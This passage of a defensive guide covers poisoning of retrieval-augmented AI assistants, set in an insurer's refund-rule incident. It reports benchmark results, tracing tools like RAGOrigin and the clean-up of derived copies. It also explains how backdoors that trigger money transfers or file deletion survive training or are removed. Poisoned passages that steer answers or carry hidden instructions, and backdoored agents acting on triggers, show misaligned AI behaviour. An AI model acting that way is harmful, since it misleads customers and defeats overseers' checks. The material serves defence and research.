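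The benchmark also includes a case where a defence made the system worse. Phantom, an attack meant to cause refusals, never succeeded against the undefended system, which answered 99% of questions correctly. When the system reworded the questions as a defence, it refused 30% of them and accuracy fell to 69%. The rewording probably caused most of these refusals.

Test results depend on the document collection as well as the defence. When Zhang and colleagues added more documents containing the correct answers, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, then to 3% when they added even more. The success rate of CorruptRAG's prose version fell from 88% to 50%, then to 20%. A defence tested on a collection with many correct documents may therefore look better than it would on the insurer's collection, where many facts appear only once.

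Even the undefended figures differ between papers. PoisonedRAG succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions in the original paper, which used a model that is no longer available, but 62% of the time in the benchmark. With TrustRAG in place, its success rate in the benchmark was 5%. With five planted passages per question, Dahal and Xiong measured a rate of 14% when they searched for the attacker's words and 2% when they used a judge. *GuardRAG* (2026) also searches for the attacker's words, but it uses an older Llama model and HotpotQA by default, and its defence starts from ten retrieved passages instead of five.

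Some results measure different things. Xu and colleagues point out that PoisonedRAG's success rate can't be ranked directly against RobustRAG's certified accuracy, or against the score for Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that shifts the opinion expressed across a whole topic. To choose between two defences, the insurer has to test both on the same collection, questions and model, against attackers with the same budget.

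### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

Xu and colleagues propose that each test report should include at least the attacker's knowledge, access and budget; whether the attacker adapted; the system under attack; the assumptions; and usefulness, delay and uncertainty. A supplier can report all of this and still have tested with easy poison, so a buyer should also ask for the raw test material.

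| Evidence to request | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- |
| All four saved answers to each question | The supplier reports only prevented attacks |
| The exact poisoned passages, with their containment and length overlap | Every passage contains the question, or nearly all are unusually short |
| Missed poison and false positives at the threshold in daily use | The supplier reports only AUROC |
| Clean accuracy, refusals and delay on the buyer's own documents | The supplier used only public question sets |
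| An adaptive test by people outside the supplier, including results without the defence | The attacker never changed the documents |
| The number of independent questions and a range for each result | The supplier gives one percentage from a small test |

When testers try to evade a detector, the buyer should also check that the search still returned the altered document and that the document still contained the false claim. Otherwise the testers may have fooled the detector with a document that could no longer harm anyone.

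The insurer should set its pass marks before the test. For questions about payments, it might require fewer than 1% of adaptive attacks to succeed, no more than 2% wrongful refusals and a delay of under three seconds. If no attack succeeded on its 300 payment questions, the defence would just meet the first mark, provided the attacks were independent. If even one succeeded, the insurer would need to run more questions or have a person check payments until the defence improved.

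## Tracing and removing poison after an attack

Poison can still get into a system that has passed these tests. Suppose one of the insurer's handlers notices that the assistant has offered a customer a full refund for cancelling within 180 days, when the real limit is 30. Somebody with a stolen password has changed the number in a shared file. If the insurer only corrects the file, copies of the false rule will remain elsewhere, and the insurer may lose evidence of how the rule got in.

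### The order of the response

1. Preserve evidence. The insurer copies the collection, the index, the assistant's memories and the logs, and records the hash of the model in use.
2. Stop writes. It pauses the indexing program, the saving of notes and the monthly retraining, and holds any refunds that depend on the rule.
3. Find the responsible entries.
4. Remove them and everything the system made from them.
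5. Retest, and only then allow writes again.
6. Notify the people who relied on wrong answers.

Tracing depends on what the insurer logged before the attack. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) assumes that the operator keeps each question and answer, the document identifiers, the passage boundaries and the exact text the model received. Without that text, the insurer can't reproduce the answer once the collection has changed.

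*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that some systems can't lawfully or safely store complete records, and suggests removing sensitive fields or deleting records sooner. The insurer's claim files contain medical details, so its general log could hold only identifiers and hashes, and the passages could go in a separate store that few people can open.

The insurer has to stop writes before the clean-up because the nightly synchronisation could copy the bad file back into the index, and the assistant could save new notes based on old false ones. If the insurer knows when the file changed, the assistant can meanwhile answer from a copy of the collection made before that date.

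### Finding the passages behind a wrong answer

A person can probably spot the passage containing "180 days" among the ten in the log. Automatic tracing helps when there are hundreds of reports, or when the wrong answer isn't explicit in the planted text.

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, was the first system for this purpose. It starts from a reported question and wrong answer:

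1. It retrieves the K passages closest to the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system removes the passages that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops once K passages have passed the check.

Repeating the search matters because a planted passage ranked twelfth moves up when the passages above it are removed. In tests of three attacks on three sets of questions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. It can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because those answers can't be linked to particular passages.

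The researchers also propose a way to recognise errors not caused by poison. After removing the poisoned passages, the operator asks the question again and attributes the error to the model if the wrong answer is the same. This is only safe if the tracing found every poisoned passage, since a missed one would also produce that answer.

Several of the same researchers later found that RAGForensics misses most of the poison in some attacks that cause refusals. Instructions inside the planted passages misled the language model judging them. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), they describe another system, RAGOrigin, which gives each passage a responsibility score.

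RAGOrigin first decides how far down the ranking to look. It sorts the collection by similarity to the question, splits it into groups of, say, five passages, and has the model answer from each group alone. It stops when only half of the groups tested so far have produced the wrong answer. If the false refund rule controls the first three groups, the system tests three more and examines 30 passages in total. Each passage u then gets the score

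RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) ÷ 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a language model predicts the question given the passage. GC measures how well it predicts the wrong answer given the passage and the question. The system first puts the three measures on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the passages examined.

In an invented example, the false refund passage has values of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8, for a score of 1.3. A genuine passage about refunds has 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7, for a score of about 0.2. Both are close to the question, but only the false one makes "180 days" more likely. A clustering program then splits the passages into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

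The table shows the share of planted passages each system missed on Natural Questions and the attack success rate after everything it flagged was deleted. The last three attacks were set up to cause refusals.

| Attack | RAGForensics: missed | RAGForensics: success after deletion | RAGOrigin: missed | RAGOrigin: success after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
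| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Across nine attacks and five sets of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean passages it examined. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards and cost less than a tenth of a cent. In tests on Natural Questions, RAGOrigin found nearly all the poisoned passages even when attackers knew the method and tried to lower those passages' scores. However, its clustering always puts some passages in a higher-scoring group, so it will flag passages even if the model made an ordinary mistake.

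Both systems need a report of a wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs no such report, so the insurer could run it on logged questions that nobody has complained about. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the probability that the model will start its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". Influential words that recur in several passages are often the attacker's answer. TRACE then repeats the calculation with those words as the target and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

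On three models, TRACE at a sensitive setting detected 95% to 100% of poisoned searches, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and took longer. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, which would mean about 1,600 false alarms a day on the insurer's 12,000 daily questions. In a small test where several clean passages agreed on the answer, the false alarm rate was 39%, because TRACE can't distinguish true agreement from false. TRACE also isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, and it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

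Sometimes a passage is useful except for one false phrase. Cui and Liu's system hides a suspected phrase and asks the model again with the rest of the passage intact. If the wrong answer disappears, the phrase was probably responsible. The insurer can restore the refund file from its previous version, but knowing the exact phrase helps it search for the same claim elsewhere.

These methods show which text supports an answer, but somebody still has to find out whether the text is false and who wrote it. An honest but outdated leaflet could also score highly. The provenance record may then help find more poison. The insurer should treat every file the stolen account changed as suspect, even if nobody has complained about it. If the poison came from a contractor's letters or an outside email, the insurer should check everything from the same author or sender.

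### Why correcting the file is not enough

In *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"), Eric (2026), a developer writing on a Taiwanese technology forum, tested a very similar case by changing a refund period from 30 to 180 days in a test policy. After Eric withdrew the false version but before the program rebuilt the searchable copy, all five test queries still retrieved 180 days. After the rebuild, none did. The test used one policy and a simple keyword search, so it can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a document can be gone from the management screen and still reach the model.

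The insurer's false refund rule could have left many more copies:

| Copy | How it arose | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages and embeddings | The indexing program split the file | Delete them by document identifier and rebuild the index |
| Cached answers | The system saved answers to common questions | Clear every answer that used the passages, or the whole cache if it has no record of sources |
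| Summary of refund rules | A model wrote it from 12 documents | Withdraw it and write it again from approved versions |
| Graph description | The graph builder merged several files | Rebuild it from approved files |
| Handlers' memories | The assistant saved "refunds within 180 days" | Delete notes that came from the file, the summary or a wrong answer |
| Training examples | Handlers gave high ratings to letters with the false rule | Remove the letters and check whether a training run used them |
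| Backups | The nightly copy included all of these | Mark them so that a later restoration doesn't bring the rule back |

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes this kind of clean-up as a search through a graph. An arrow runs from one item to another if the system used the first to make the second. If F is the set of bad items, the insurer must withdraw

C(F) = F and every item that can be reached from F by following the arrows.

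For example, the arrows might run from the refund file to a passage, then to the summary, and then to a handler's note. The system withdraws all four before rebuilding anything, so that nobody uses a false copy during the repair. It then makes each replacement from valid sources and publishes it only after a check.

The method needs a complete record of what came from what. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that memory systems that condense many notes into a summary may already have destroyed that record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a clean-up as complete only for the copies someone has found. If the record has gaps, the insurer should discard all the summaries and rebuild them from approved documents.

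The insurer shouldn't assume that a product's delete button does this. *Lightfoot* (2026) reports that only 5 of 17 open-source programs for building graphs from documents let users delete a single document. None of the five has documentation or tests showing that the graph after deletion matches one built without the document. The insurer can test this by adding a marked document, deleting it and comparing the result with a graph built without it. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted embedding can still affect which of the remaining passages a search returns, so even the index may need to be rebuilt from scratch.

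Searching an agent's memory for the false statement is also unreliable. A search for "180 days" would miss a note that says "about six months". *MemCut* (2026), which studied private facts instead of poison, tested whether a reader could work out a deleted fact from related items left in memory. The reader could recover 85% to 99% of the facts after the system deleted the statement of the fact and everything derived from it, and 48% to 86% after a wider clean-up based on search. A false refund rule would probably leave fewer traces than a private fact, because hints about a person's life are scattered over many conversations.

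Source labels work better. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory, includes a test with 30 planted entries of five kinds. It scores each recovery procedure as

RC = harmonic mean of (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

so that deleting nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, and removed four of the five kinds of poison. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false facts sounded plausible.

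### Retesting and notifying people

The insurer should ask the original question again in a new session, then try reworded versions and related questions, such as how much a customer gets back after 100 days. It should also check the text the model received, because an assistant can answer "30 days" correctly while the false passage is still among its sources, and a differently worded question might still produce the false rule. The insurer should repeat the test after the next nightly synchronisation and whenever it restores a backup.

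The log also lists the answers that used the false rule or one of its copies. Suppose it lists 140 answers, 35 of which went into letters to customers. The insurer should tell the handlers, correct the letters and review any refunds it has paid. The legal department must decide whether to honour a 180-day period the insurer has already offered in writing. If the log doesn't go back far enough, the insurer should warn everyone who asked about refunds during the time missing from the log.

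### Choosing how to repair a model

The false rule may also have reached the model's parameters if the monthly training used letters that contained it. The insurer then has four choices:

| Repair | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore an earlier version | A saved copy from before the attack | Later training is lost |
| Train further on clean data | Trusted examples | A backdoor may survive |
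| Remove the backdoor with a targeted method | Access to the parameters | Success is hard to confirm without the trigger |
| Retrain | Clean data and a trusted starting model | Cost |

Restoring an earlier model is the best choice for the refund rule. If the letters entered the training set in September, the insurer can go back to August's model and repeat the later training without them. This doesn't help if the model the insurer originally downloaded already had a backdoor, because every saved version then contains it.

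Further training on clean data is simple but unreliable. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training. Even if a backdoor fades, as the German one did in tests by Souly and colleagues, a defender can't confirm this without knowing its trigger.

In August 2026, Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). The defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into the suspect agent, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The researchers used one model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers included a city, a network address and a formal writing style, and the hidden actions included transferring money and deleting files.

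Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the new behaviour, so a defender should choose a harmless action for the second backdoor. The next step removed most of the survivors, but the result depended on what the agent learned to do:

- When it learned to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.
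- When it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in only 14 of 18 runs.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When several were present, adding another backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals, although the full procedure still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activations after its behaviour returned to normal. Later training might restore the harmful behaviour from these traces, but the experiments didn't test this.

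Other methods change the parameters more directly. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model on a small amount of clean data and merges its parameters with those of the suspect model. It also adds neutral explanations of the user's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. In tests of eight attacks on five models, its best result was a 98% reduction in attack success.

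Neuron pruning switches off the neurons that a backdoor depends on. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, pruned 0.1% of the neurons in six models. Attack success fell by more than 95% in relative terms, for instance from 60% to under 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. To find those neurons, the method looks for tokens that make the model process harmful requests like harmless ones. It may therefore miss a backdoor that changes a refund deadline, because questions about refunds are already harmless.

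*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports that different backdoors partly rely on the same internal features. Suppressing one of these features made a backdoor planted by fine-tuning 96% less successful, but a similar one planted by model editing only 42% less successful. Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning also made new backdoors less likely to form. The insurer could try this in its monthly retraining, though it would need sparse autoencoders that fit its model.

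Latent adversarial training is another option. During training, a program disturbs the model's activations in the way most likely to cause bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to specify what counts as bad behaviour, which is easier for an unauthorised payment than for a subtly wrong letter.

### Judging removal when the trigger is unknown

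A planted fact is fairly easy to check for. The insurer can ask the repaired model about refunds in many wordings, with retrieval switched off so that the answers come from the model's parameters.

If the trigger is unknown, nobody can measure the original backdoor's success rate before and after the repair, but the insurer can test the repair method on backdoors it plants itself. It plants a different test backdoor in each of several copies of the suspect model, then applies the same repair to all of them. If the repair removes all of 20 test backdoors, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as for the scanner's false alarms. The estimate also assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles the test ones, so the insurer should vary the triggers, the actions they trigger and the way it plants the backdoors.

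The insurer should then repeat the scans and the trial runs with fake credentials from the supplier check. A clean scan after the repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repair may have removed the signs the scanner relies on without removing the backdoor. The insurer should therefore keep monitoring tool calls and confirming payments. It should also keep an isolated copy of the original model. If somebody later discovers the trigger, the insurer can test it on both versions to find out whether the repair worked.

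### When retraining is worth its cost

For the insurer, retraining means choosing another base model and repeating the fine-tuning on its checked letters, which is far cheaper than training a language model from scratch. Suppose a triggered backdoor could cost $2 million, and the insurer puts the chance that the attacker will try to use it at 20%. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the full procedure failed to bring the original backdoor below 5% in 5 of 40 runs, or 12.5%. If the insurer assumes the same failure rate, the expected loss after a repair is

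$2,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.125 = $50,000

so it should retrain if the new fine-tuning and tests cost less than that. If the assistant can't make payments without a person's approval, the possible loss is smaller and a repair may be enough.

Retraining costs much more for a developer that trained its own model from scratch. It makes sense if the model controls something where even one triggered failure would be unacceptable, or if the developer planned to train a replacement soon anyway. The developer must first find the poison in its data, because training on the same data could install the backdoor again. Removing half the poison may not be enough. If an attacker planted 500 documents, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a working backdoor.
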